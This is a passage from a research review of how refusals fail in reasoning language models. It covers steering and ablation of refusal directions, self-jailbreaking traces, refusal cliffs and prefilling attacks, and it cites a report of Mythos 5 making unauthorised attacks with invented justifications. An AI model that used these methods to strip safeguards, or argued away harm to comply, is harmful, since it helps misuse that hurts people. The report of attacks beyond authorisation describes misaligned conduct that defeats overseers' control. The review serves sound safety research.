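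The second support would explain why half of the refusals survived a trace the model wrote under steering. With the steering off, the model rereads the request and can recognise the harm again, whatever the trace concluded. *Question, Then Affirm* gives some evidence that texts with the same stated meaning can leave a model in different internal states. It selected 13 cases in which a model refused a statement but didn't refuse the same content phrased as a question followed by an affirmation. Restoring the internal difference between the two versions brought back the refusal in 12 of the 13. The researchers chose the cases for this mismatch, so the figure doesn't measure how common the mismatch is.

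### How far the original trace defends the refusal

With the same steering, compliance was 39% when the model kept its original reasoning trace and 70% when it had no trace. The 95% intervals (30 to 49% and 60 to 78%) don't overlap, so the original trace helped preserve refusals. Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that the trace actively counteracts the steering.

That conclusion depends on a condition missing from the table, an unsteered model with no trace. If the model complied with 31% of the requests in that condition, steering would add 39 points without a trace, the same as with the original trace. The trace would then support refusal without weakening the effect of steering. If the model complied with 0%, steering would add 70 points without a trace and 39 with it, and the stronger conclusion would hold. *SafeChain* found that R1 models were safer with their reasoning disabled,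 which suggests that the missing figure may be low, but it used different requests.

The same condition matters for the paper's proposed defence, in which a system would suppress the trace whenever it detected a refusal signal in the activations, so that the reasoning couldn't override the refusal. Its success depends on how often the model refuses with no trace and no steering. The defence would probably backfire against someone who can alter the activations, since steering succeeded more often without the original trace. Users of a hosted model normally can't alter them, so the defence is more plausible there.

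Some of the original traces also argued only weakly for refusal. In one example, the request is for help breaking into a company's network, and the unsteered trace goes through the stages of an attack before briefly mentioning the law, so steering had little opposing reasoning to overcome. If many of the 39 reversals were like this, a trace that does argue for refusal protects the model better than the average suggests. Sorting the requests by whether the original trace argued for refusal would test this.

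### Which part of the trace does the work

Yang and colleagues noticed that the original traces tended to give ethical reasons that the rewritten ones left out. They didn't check this across all the samples or test whether deleting the ethical sentences would change the answer. The experiment shows that replacing the whole trace affects the answer, but not which sentences are responsible.

In one pair of traces, the user requests a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. In the original trace, the model first notes what the user is asking for, then considers the damage to the person's reputation and decides to decline. In the rewritten trace, it begins by saying that it needs to write the article and goes straight on to choosing a president. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that this kind of difference in the opening could decide the outcome in the same model.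 If the opening sentence largely determines both the ethical reasons and the answer, those reasons might matter less than they appear to. Researchers could test this by giving the model only the first sentence of each trace, without steering. They could also delete the ethical sentences from a complete trace to test whether those sentences affect the answer.

Greedy decoding limits what the results can show about this. It always picks the most probable next token, so each request has one trace and one answer per condition. Like a majority label, a single answer can hide a refusal that has only weakened. Greedy decoding also leaves out the other traces the model might have sampled, which can lead to opposite answers. Some of the 100 refusals might therefore have become compliance in a sampled run without any intervention.

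The guard model's labelling errors add some noise. For instance, one of the paper's examples of compliance describes malware in general terms, then recommends that the user study defence instead. The increases from 39% to 70% to 94% are too large to come from such errors alone. But the errors could explain the gap between 39% for steering and 48% for the rewritten trace, so the experiment can't establish which of the two has the larger effect.

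The paper reports no comparison with steering in random directions, the control that Cox and colleagues used for yes-or-no answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which challenges the single-direction account, steers with random vectors and with random sets of the model's internal features. Using the same controls here would show how much of the 39% is specific to refusal. All of these results come from one distilled model, so they may not carry over to a model such as GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety.

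### Removing the direction from four reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested ablation on the four models from their resampling experiments. They let each model write a new trace as well as a new answer, so the intervention could affect the answer both directly and through the trace. They also built the direction differently, comparing requests that a model consistently refused with requests from the same harmful and borderline pool that it consistently answered, rather than comparing harmful requests with everyday ones. This reduces the chance that the direction mainly represents harm.

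For each model, they calculated one direction from the tokens between the user's prompt and the trace, and another from all the tokens in the trace. They then removed each one, at every layer and every token, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT. The first two columns of results below cover 24 requests that all four models had refused. The last three cover the full test set of 487 requests, where a request counts as refused if its average score is below 0.4.

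| Model | Score after removing trace direction | Score after removing prompt direction | Refused before | Refused after (trace direction) | Refused after (prompt direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 0.294 | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.713 | 0.819 | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.604 | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.519 | 0.562 | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

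Ablation seems to remove nearly all refusals on the full test set. But the 0.4 cutoff applies to an average, so a request that the model refuses on half its runs and fully answers on the others counts as not refused. The 24 requests are a harder test, and most of their scores are well below 1. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the method is less reliable than in chat models.

A model can score low because it fails to finish its answers, even if it no longer refuses. With the prompt direction removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 39.9% of its runs on the 24 requests, and some of its traces went into endless loops or turned into gibberish. The researchers scored unfinished runs as 0, so for an overall average of 0.562, the finished runs must have averaged about 0.562/0.601, or 0.94. Removing the prompt direction therefore removed the refusal but often left the model unable to answer. With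 the trace direction removed, only 4.1% of runs were unfinished, so refusals or poor answers must explain most of the shortfall.

Ablating the trace direction also damaged the models' ordinary reasoning. The researchers tested the ablated models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBEH Mini). Ten of the 12 scores fell, typically by 5 to 30% of their original value. The direction therefore seems to overlap with something these models use for reasoning in general. The loss also makes the StrongREJECT scores harder to interpret, because a model that reasons less well may write less specific answers even when it no longer refuses.

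The two studies report different figures for the distilled Llama model. With a direction from the end of the prompt and a new trace, steering produced 94% compliance, while ablation produced an average score of 0.294. Steering can push activations beyond the neutral point, and Yang and colleagues' direction may include more of the model's recognition of harm. The requests, sampling and scoring also differed, so finding the cause would require running both methods on the same requests.

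Other results also disagree about how much a single direction controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports strong control of refusal in both directions in Qwen3-14B, another reasoning model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the large effect of ablation in the table conflicts with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that no single-direction edit removed the model's refusals and kept its text coherent. The incomplete runs may partly explain this conflict, but they were rare when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the trace direction. The effect probably depends a good deal on which tokens and requests are used to compute the direction. The prompt and trace directions had generally low similarity in all four models, which Yamaguchi and colleagues take as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal.

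### Separate signals for harm, refusal and reliance on the trace

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a workshop study of GPT-OSS-120B, separates three signals in the model's activations. The first, present before any reasoning, represents how harmful the request is. The second is the usual refusal direction. The third represents whether the reasoning trace fits the request, and it influences whether the model relies on its reasoning or keeps questioning it.

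Some refusals in the crossed experiment may have persisted despite a rewritten trace because the model gives little weight to a trace that doesn't fit the request. However, nobody has looked for this signal in the distilled Llama model.

The signals also respond differently to steering. Changing the harm signal shifts behaviour gradually, but large changes damage the model's abilities. The refusal signal best separates refusals from compliance, yet steering with it is unreliable and tends to make the model reason endlessly, much like the loops in GPT-OSS-20B.

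## Checking whether a model reasons its way out of refusing unprompted

In the prefilling and steering experiments, researchers supplied whatever reversed the refusal. But some reasoning models, given only a plainly harmful request, write in the trace that it is harmful and then carry it out.

A model can abandon a refusal unprompted in at least two ways. In self-jailbreaking, the model convinces itself that the request is harmless, usually by inventing an innocent purpose for the user. In a refusal cliff, the model's internal tendency to refuse persists through the reasoning but falls in the last few tokens before the answer. The two need different fixes, but they can't be distinguished by compliance rate because both produce the same kind of harmful answer.

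### Inventing an innocent purpose

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had taught them to reason using harmless material, mostly mathematics, science and code. The models include the small DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, one of Nvidia's Nemotron models and three sizes of s1.1, a Qwen model trained on only 1,000 worked problems.

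In one example, a user asks s1.1-7B for a strategy to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. The model's reasoning first describes this as a serious crime, then suggests that the user might be "a security professional trying to test defenses", although the user had said nothing about security testing. The model's answer recommends working with an insider who has access to the payment system.

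Yong and Bach gave each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, and had GPT-5 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The nine reasoning models complied with 60 to 95% of the requests, while the models they were derived from complied with less than 5%.

The second range is high partly because any rating above 1 counted as compliance, so even a mostly unhelpful answer with one real detail counted. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a guard model to judge responses to the same 313 requests and found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with 37% and its Qwen-7B counterpart with 49%. Both rates are still far above 5%.

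GPT-5 also marked sentences in which a model reasoned its way towards complying. Compared with hand labels for 250 traces, it was right about 93.9% of the traces it flagged and found 93.0% of the traces that had such a sentence. Between 20 and 60% of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one of these self-jailbreaking sentences. In the rest, the model complied without such reasoning, so self-jailbreaking explains only part of the problem, as Yong and Bach acknowledge.

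The arguments fall into six types: a benign user, a hypothetical question, a good outcome, a legal exception, an educational purpose and a work of fiction. None of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user", appeared in s1.1's training examples, so the model didn't learn them there.

Yong and Bach argue that the models still know the requests are harmful. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This is partly true by definition, because GPT-5 was instructed to count a sentence as self-jailbreaking only if the model understood the harm. When asked directly, three of the model families labelled 95 to 99% of the requests unsafe. But the test included no harmless requests, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

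### Whether the argument causes the compliance

Ri and colleagues found that most changes of stance in a trace have no detectable effect on the answer. An invented purpose might likewise justify a decision the model has already made. One of Yong and Bach's own measurements is some evidence for this. They took s1.1-7B's activations at the last token of the request, before any reasoning, and projected them onto a direction for compliance. The result was much higher than for the Qwen model from which s1.1-7B was trained, so the training had already moved the model towards compliance by that point.

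They also built a direction for perceived harm, using system prompts that told the model to treat every request as harmful or as harmless. Across 102 hand-labelled cases, they compared the activations before and after a self-jailbreaking sentence. They then had the model rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer marked it as self-jailbreaking, and repeated the measurement:

| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived harm |
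|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

The preceding text was identical, and the rewritten sentence was also new text, so the self-jailbreaking sentence itself must have caused the difference. Yong and Bach added this control for ICLR 2026, whereas the October 2025 preprint relied on projections and steering.

However, the control measures only activations, not answers. A sentence about an innocent user could lower perceived harm even if the answer was already settled. To test directly whether the sentence affects the answer, one could let the model continue from each version and count the refusals.

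The steering experiment comes closer to showing why the model complies. Without steering, about 90% of the answers were rated 3, meaning they accurately outlined how to do what the user asked. When Yong and Bach pushed the activations towards perceived harm just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often, and a stronger push led to more refusals. Restoring the perception of harm can therefore restore the refusal. This doesn't show that losing that perception caused the compliance, since the same push might also make the model refuse harmless requests.

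### Conceding the harm and adding a warning

A model can also comply without first arguing that the request is harmless. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits reasoning traces into three stages: identifying a risk, analysing it and planning the response. In the paper's first experiment, models identified the risk in 94.2% of harmful requests, yet 52.3% of the answers were unsafe.

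They then used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to classify the reasoning of five models on about 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak:

| Type | What happens in the trace | Share of traces, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The model decides that a disclaimer makes a harmful answer acceptable | 46–53% |
| Benign reframing | The model reinterprets the user's intent as innocent | 36–48% |
| Harm not identified | The model doesn't recognise the danger | 1–9% |
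| Logical fallacy | The request contains a contradiction that misleads the model | 0.5–2.4% |

These shares are useful for comparing the types, but not for estimating how often models fail. They leave only 0.15 to 4% of traces as safe, yet the same paper reports a 38.8% attack success rate for Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak. Either the sample consisted mostly of failures, or the classifier assigned one of the types to many traces that led to safe answers. The third type isn't self-jailbreaking in Yong and Bach's sense, because the model's reasoning never identifies a harm to argue away.

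The warning type is the most common in four of the five models, and none of Yong and Bach's six types matches it. A model that plans to add a disclaimer can treat the request as harmful throughout its reasoning. Its perceived harm might stay high while it decides to comply, so a test based only on a fall in perceived harm could miss the change.

### Repairing the reasoning with a few examples

Yong and Bach's repair uses STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which the reasoning identifies the safety policy that a request violates and then refuses. They mixed 50 of these into s1.1's 1,000 training problems and retrained the model from the original Qwen. Mathematics and science scores held up, while compliance with harmful requests fell sharply:

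| Requests | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama version | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

Yong and Bach claim refusal rates above 95%. The Qwen version reached that on StrongREJECT, but the Llama version reached only about 92%, and both did worse on WildJailbreak's disguised requests. Training Llama on all of STAR-1, which has twenty times as many examples of the same kind, helped only a little, lowering compliance to 7.8% on StrongREJECT and 21.4% on WildJailbreak. Yong and Bach suggest adding disguised requests to the training data. They report no over-refusal rate, so part of the improvement could come from a general reluctance to answer.

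About 37% of the repaired model's safe answers still followed a trace with self-jailbreaking. In one of these traces, the user asks for a virus that infects a computer at startup. The model reasonably considers whether the user might be curious or in an educational setting, then decides to refuse anyway. After the repair, the model still seems able to imagine an innocent purpose but is less likely to act on it. A monitor that flagged every sentence suggesting an innocent purpose would therefore flag many correct refusals.

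Mao and colleagues' method, Chain-of-Guardrail, makes training examples from the model's own failed traces, starting from 15,000 harmful requests. In one version, the model rewrites its risk analysis and plan, then trains on the whole corrected trace. In the other, it keeps the flawed reasoning, adds a self-check and trains only on the check and the answer. The training loss for an output made of tokens o₁, o₂ and so on is:

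L = −Σ mᵢ log P(oᵢ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁)

Here mᵢ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for the flawed reasoning, which stays in context. This trains the model to recover from flawed reasoning without training it to produce that reasoning.

On WildJailbreak, rewriting lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3-32B from 35.2% to 3.2%, and the self-check lowered it to 8.8%. Scores on graduate-level science questions fell from 65.7% to about 62% with either version. The main comparison doesn't include over-refusal.

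### A refusal that disappears just before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, examined reasoning models' activations to find where refusal stops being likely. They trained a probe on the last layer's activations at the final token before the answer, then applied it at every position from the start of the request onwards. The probe outputs a refusal score, which is the estimated probability that the model will refuse.

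In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped abruptly in the fixed sequence of tokens that ends the trace. Models that refused more reliably, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

Like the refusal direction in chat models, this probe may partly detect harm instead of refusal, because it was trained on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. If so, a high plateau would mean only that the model still represents the request as harmful, which it would likely also do when it is about to answer with a warning attached.

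The probe was also trained only on the final token. Its accuracy of over 95% is therefore weak evidence about the plateau, which covers positions outside its training data. The comparison with safer models helps, but a better probe would be trained separately at each position to distinguish harmful requests the model refused from harmful requests it answered.

The closing tokens are nearly the same in every trace, so Yin and colleagues suspected that the drop comes from information the model retrieves from earlier text. Attention heads, small components within each layer, do this retrieval. To measure a head's contribution, they took only what that head adds to the activations at the drop, Δh, and passed it through the probe:

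s = w·Δh + b

A low s means the head pushes the model away from refusal. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, had strongly negative effects. Yin and colleagues call them refusal suppression heads. Setting the output of 3% of heads to zero brought attack success below 10%. The abstract describes this as 3% of the suppression heads, but the experiment uses 3% as the cutoff for selecting them, which suggests 3% of all heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, that would be about 31.

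The answers changed as well as the probe's reading, which is better evidence than the score alone that these heads contribute to compliance. Disabling the same number of random heads would show how specific the effect is. Yin and colleagues don't recommend the method as a practical fix, because removing heads can damage other abilities and the model may compensate for the loss.

### Choosing training examples by the size of the drop

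Their proposed repair is further training on the requests where the model loses the most refusal score. If I is the score on the plateau and I′ the score just before the answer, the misalignment score is:

MS = I − I′

A request with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 has an MS of 0.7, so it would be chosen ahead of one that falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Yin and colleagues selected 700 of 40,000 safety examples this way, about 1.7%, and compared the results with larger training sets:

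| Training examples | JailbreakBench ASR (Llama-8B / Qwen-7B) | WildJailbreak ASR (Llama-8B / Qwen-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a guard model | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% |
| 700 chosen by the drop | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |

Both models are R1 distillations. The 700 examples achieve most of the improvement, but attacks still succeed two to six times as often as with the full set. The paper's introduction gives a figure of less than 5%, while the table gives 3 to 6%.

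The table has no result for 700 examples chosen at random, so we can't tell how much the selection contributes. Yong and Bach chose their 50 examples at random and still reduced compliance to under 10% on StrongREJECT. Their data and training differed, but a small set may work well however it is chosen.

### A conflicting result at the first token

*First Token Matters* instead places the loss of refusal at the start of the trace, in some of the same distilled models. It took refusal directions from ordinary chat models of the same families and projected the reasoning models' activations onto them. The projections stayed fairly close to the chat models' while the reasoning models processed the request, then fell at the first token the reasoning models generated.

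Starting the reasoning with the word "Safety" cut attack success from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen one. A related eight-token opening also raised the Llama model's over-refusal rate from 5.2% to 22.4%, so some of the gain probably comes from the model becoming more cautious in general.

Both findings could be right. Yin and colleagues' score climbs during the reasoning, so the refusal signal could drop when the model starts to write, recover when the model identifies the harm, and drop again before the answer. But the two studies measure different directions, and each finds its drop at tokens that are nearly the same in every trace. For instance, nearly all traces open with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that end in refusal. A drop there may reflect the start of a standard phrase, so it is essential to compare refused and answered requests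 at the same position.

### How to tell the failures apart

The following procedure combines these studies' methods. It needs an open-weight model because the probe and the resampling require access that developers of proprietary models rarely give.

1. Collect harmful requests that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, and sample several traces for each.
2. Read the traces and mark any change from concern about harm to a reason for complying, including a plan to add a warning. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a set of labelled traces, offers 16 sentence labels grouped as harmful, safety-preserving or neutral.
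3. Train probes on harmful requests alone, contrasting refusals with compliances at several positions. Plot the average score for each group separately. Show the closing tokens one by one, since a scale from 0 to 100% of the trace would squeeze them into a single point.
4. Resample at least 32 times from just before the marked sentence, just after it and at the end of the reasoning, both with forced answers and with the reasoning allowed to finish.
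5. Replace the marked sentence with a rewritten one, as Yong and Bach did, and count the final refusals.

With only 32 answers at each cut, the smallest significant change near a 50% refusal rate is about 25 percentage points. The results should resemble one of these patterns:

| Trace | Probe score | Refusals after resampling | Likely failure | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the harm away | Falls at that sentence | Fall after that sentence | Self-jailbreaking | Examples that consider an innocent purpose and reject it |
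| Argues the harm away | Already low | Equally rare before and after | Excuse for an earlier decision | Training that changes the initial leaning |
| Continues to favour refusal | High until the closing tokens | Rare even when the trace ends in favour of refusing | Refusal cliff | Examples with the largest drop, training the step from trace to answer |
| Never mentions harm | Low throughout | Rare at every cut | Harm not recognised | Examples that teach the model to recognise the harm |

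A high refusal score that drops late isn't enough to diagnose a refusal cliff. If the model argues for complying near the end of its trace, the probe's score may be lagging behind that argument. The clearest case is when the model concludes in its trace that it should refuse, then complies in its answer. Since the reasoning was already right in that case, correcting it would achieve little.

Some models will show a mixture. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop shrank and the model refused more often, so the drop depends on the preceding reasoning as well as the closing tokens. Other experiments also found that long, harmless reasoning can weaken refusal signals.

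### Evidence from models released in 2026

It is unclear whether models released in 2026 show either failure. The models in the self-jailbreaking and refusal cliff studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and *First Token Matters*, from September 2026, tests no newer ones.

The closest evidence concerns agents that act on their own. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute involving Mythos 5, a 2026 Anthropic model. When Mythos 5 and other models carried out unauthorised attacks, they explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In some runs, a model dropped a planned attack on one target after considering the harm, then later attacked another.

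The investigators also counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a configuration file that the software it was attacking was maintained by an AI agent and not by a human. This resembles self-jailbreaking, since the model invents a fact that makes the harm seem smaller. But no user had made a harmful request for the model to refuse, and counting justifications doesn't show whether they caused the attacks. Resampling from just before each justification would test whether they did.

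## Testing refusals against prefilled answers

In self-jailbreaking, the model itself writes the text that undermines its refusal, while in a prefilled answer someone else writes it. Refusals that depend on the first few tokens should fail when the answer is prefilled. In 2024, two of the best-known open chat models often failed to refuse under this test.

### The original evidence for shallow alignment

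Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which had learned from general text but had no safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, and gave both models the answer up to each position in turn. At position k, they measured how much the two models' predictions of the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

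KL(k) = Σ P_chat(v) × log(P_chat(v) / P_base(v))

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. KL is 0 when the two models' predictions are identical. If there were only two possible tokens, and the refusing one had a probability of 99% under the chat model and 1% under the base model, KL would be about 4.5.

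For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the KL divergence between the chat and base models was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had started, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. Some of the early peak may be unrelated to safety, since chat training also changes how a model opens harmless answers.

Qi and colleagues then showed that opening an answer with a refusal makes even base models much less likely to give harmful answers. Without such an opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. "I apologize" alone lowered both to about 14%. General text rarely follows a refusal with the thing refused, so the base models already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety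 training could therefore look successful even if it only taught the model to begin its answers with a refusal.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0, the whole answer's probability is also 0, even if the model would be certain to write the rest after that token. In this extreme case, the model would pass any test that lets it write its own first token, but would comply every time someone supplied the harmful one.

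Real models were less extreme. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with almost none of the requests in normal use. It complied with 42.1% when the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and with 51.5%, 56.1% and 57.0% when 10, 20 and 40 tokens were. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens. But even after 40 tokens of harmful text, over 40% of the attempts didn't produce a harmful answer, so safety training had some effect beyond the first few tokens.

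Fine-tuning also did the most to undo the safety training at the start of the answer. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the same model's compliance from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed its predictions most at the first few positions.

Later measurements link safety training that reaches deeper into a response with greater resistance to prefilling, as Qi and colleagues expected when they proposed training models to recover from harmful openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form at positions 20 to 100, and that the resulting models resisted prefilled answers better.

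### Three tests that papers often merge

A chat model without a reasoning trace allows only one kind of prefilling. With a reasoning model, the tester can insert text in the trace or in the answer, and can let the model reason first or prevent it. Papers often call all of these "prefilling attacks", but they test different things:

| Test | What the tester supplies | What the model writes | Chance to reconsider |
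|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer after reasoning | The opening of the answer | The whole trace, then the rest of the answer | The model has its own reasoning to draw on, but can't add to the trace |
| Prefilled answer without reasoning | An empty trace and the opening of the answer | The rest of the answer | Only by breaking off in the middle of the answer |
| Prefilled reasoning | The opening of the trace | The rest of the trace and the whole answer | In the rest of the trace, and again when the answer begins |

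A model has the most room to recover when its reasoning is prefilled. This test usually supplies a short opening written as if the model will comply, whereas the two-way test on GPT-OSS-20B supplied an argument for complying.

The most direct way to test whether reasoning makes a refusal deeper is to prefill the start of the answer after the model has reasoned. The tester lets the model finish its trace, inserts a compliant opening, and samples the rest of the answer many times. As a control, the tester samples answers from the same trace without the opening. If the model concludes in the trace that it should refuse but complies after the inserted opening, its refusal still depended on how the answer began. The large studies of open-weight models used the other two tests, so they didn't measure this.

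All three tests can also be run in reverse, by prefilling the start of a refusal to a harmless request. A model that can't recover from a mistaken "I cannot" has the same weakness, but here it results in over-refusal.

### Results from 50 open-weight models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest survey of prefilling. It covers 50 models from six developers and 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, the researchers tried 23 types of opening in five versions each, or 115 attempts, and compared the results with 115 attempts without prefilling. An attempt counted as a success only if two guard models both judged the output to be substantial help. Neither guard model saw the prefilled words, so the researchers' own text could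 not be scored as the model's.

Every model was vulnerable to prefilled answers. When an attack counted as successful if any of 115 attempts worked, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly all models and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, one of the most resistant. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

These rates describe a persistent attacker, and they say little about a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

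1 − (1 − p)¹¹⁵

If each attempt had only a 0.25% chance of producing harmful output, 115 attempts would give a 25% success rate. This is why it matters that the baseline used the same number of attempts. With no prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 produced harmful output for 83% of the requests just because the researchers asked 115 times.

The survey also counts harmful reasoning as a success even if the final answer refuses. In most of the reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the harmful material appeared almost entirely in the reasoning trace, and a refusal often followed. Struppek and colleagues justify the rule by pointing out that this material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions. The rule makes sense for open-weight models, because their users can read the trace. But many of the responses counted as successes ended in a refusal, so the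 reported rates are not compliance rates in the usual sense.

The choice of test greatly changed the attack success rate against GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers prefilled the model's reasoning, the success rate over all 115 attempts was 25%. When they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer, it was at least 99%. The model's resistance evidently depended on having a chance to reason.

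That resistance also depended partly on the openings tried. A reasoning prefill written for GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 92.2% of requests, and one written for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 54.8%, compared with about 32% for the best general-purpose type. Also ending Qwen3-Next Thinking's reasoning early raised its rate to 83.8%. A low success rate with standard openings is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester has also tried openings adapted to the model.

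Skipping the reasoning can make the model's answers less accurate. GPT-OSS-120B normally scored 96.2% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems, but with an empty trace and a prefilled answer, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every type of opening. This may limit misuse that needs difficult reasoning. It offers less protection against requests for facts the model can recall, which made up most of the requests in the survey.

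### What the 5.8% figure measures

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open-weight models, and their results are often used as evidence that reasoning protects against prefilling. They placed the same compliant text either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's output. Text at the start of the output prefills the model's reasoning when reasoning mode is on and its answer when reasoning mode is off.

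Placing the text at the end of the prompt raised the average attack success rate by 2.8 percentage points in reasoning mode and 5.0 in non-reasoning mode. Placing it at the start of the output raised the rate by 34.6 and 41.4 points, respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to judge what a user writes, but not to question text that appears as their own.

The 5.8% is the difference, apparently in percentage points, between the two modes' average success rates under the strongest forced opening. Reasoning mode did better, but the gap is small compared with the 35 to 41 points that the opening added to the success rates in both modes. The two averages also cover different models, because some of the 32 models always reason and others never do. Differences in the models' safety training could explain part of the gap or make it look smaller than it is.

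Ten of the models can run with or without reasoning, which makes for a fairer comparison. In most of them, forced openings worked less often with reasoning on. On AdvBench, the set of blunt requests, the attack succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 0% of the time with reasoning and 35.2% without. But turning reasoning off also moves the forced opening from the trace to the answer, so the comparison changes two things at once.

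Li and colleagues' success rate includes any output with a harmful trace or a harmful answer, which puts reasoning mode at a disadvantage. They also report traces and answers separately for nine reasoning models on one test set. Under the strongest opening, 26.0% of traces and 16.6% of answers were harmful, and 32.5% of outputs had a harmful trace, a harmful answer or both. So about 15.9% had a harmful trace and a safe answer, while 6.5% had a safe trace and a harmful answer. Counting only answers would cut the reported rate by about half.

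The same correction changes the findings for ordinary prompts. Without an attack, reasoning mode often looked less safe. Across four models on the same test set, the success rate was 16.3% with reasoning and 9.3% without. Counting only the answers lowers the rate with reasoning to 10.8%, which removes most of the difference. The effect also varied by model. Reasoning raised the share of harmful answers from 7.0% to 13.3% in Qwen3-32B and lowered it from 14.9% to 9.1% in GLM-4.5-Air. With disguised requests, reasoning helped the GPT-OSS models and GLM-4.5-Air but made several Qwen models worse. Reasoning therefore protects fairly consistently against forced openings but inconsistently against harmful prompts.

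Li and colleagues also supplied openings to commercial models through their public interfaces. These are the success rates on AdvBench:

| Model | No attack | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

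(The paper's text attributes the Gemini 3 Flash figures to Gemini 3 Pro.) A low rate can mean that the model recovered from the prefill or that the interface never made it continue from the supplied words. Grok's service, for instance, returned errors from a separate safety system. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate is the most informative, because Anthropic's interface supported prefilling for that model, though only with extended reasoning off. The model still mostly refused, which suggests that a model can resist a prefilled answer without a reasoning trace in which to reconsider it.

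### When the reasoning fails and the answer holds

A test needs to label the reasoning trace and the answer separately if the trace can turn harmful while the answer still refuses. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five models harmful requests with and without prefilled reasoning and measured how often the two labels differed. They count a trace as safe if the model recognises the harm in at least one sentence and uses that to refuse, stop or redirect, or if a guard model classifies the whole trace as safe.

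These are their results on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, before and after prefilling:

| Model | Traces that recognise the harm and act on it | Safe answers | Trace and answer disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 89.1% → 52.1% | 99.4% → 97.4% | 5.8% → 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3-8B | 90.7% → 53.4% | 99.4% → 87.9% | 2.6% → 33.2% |
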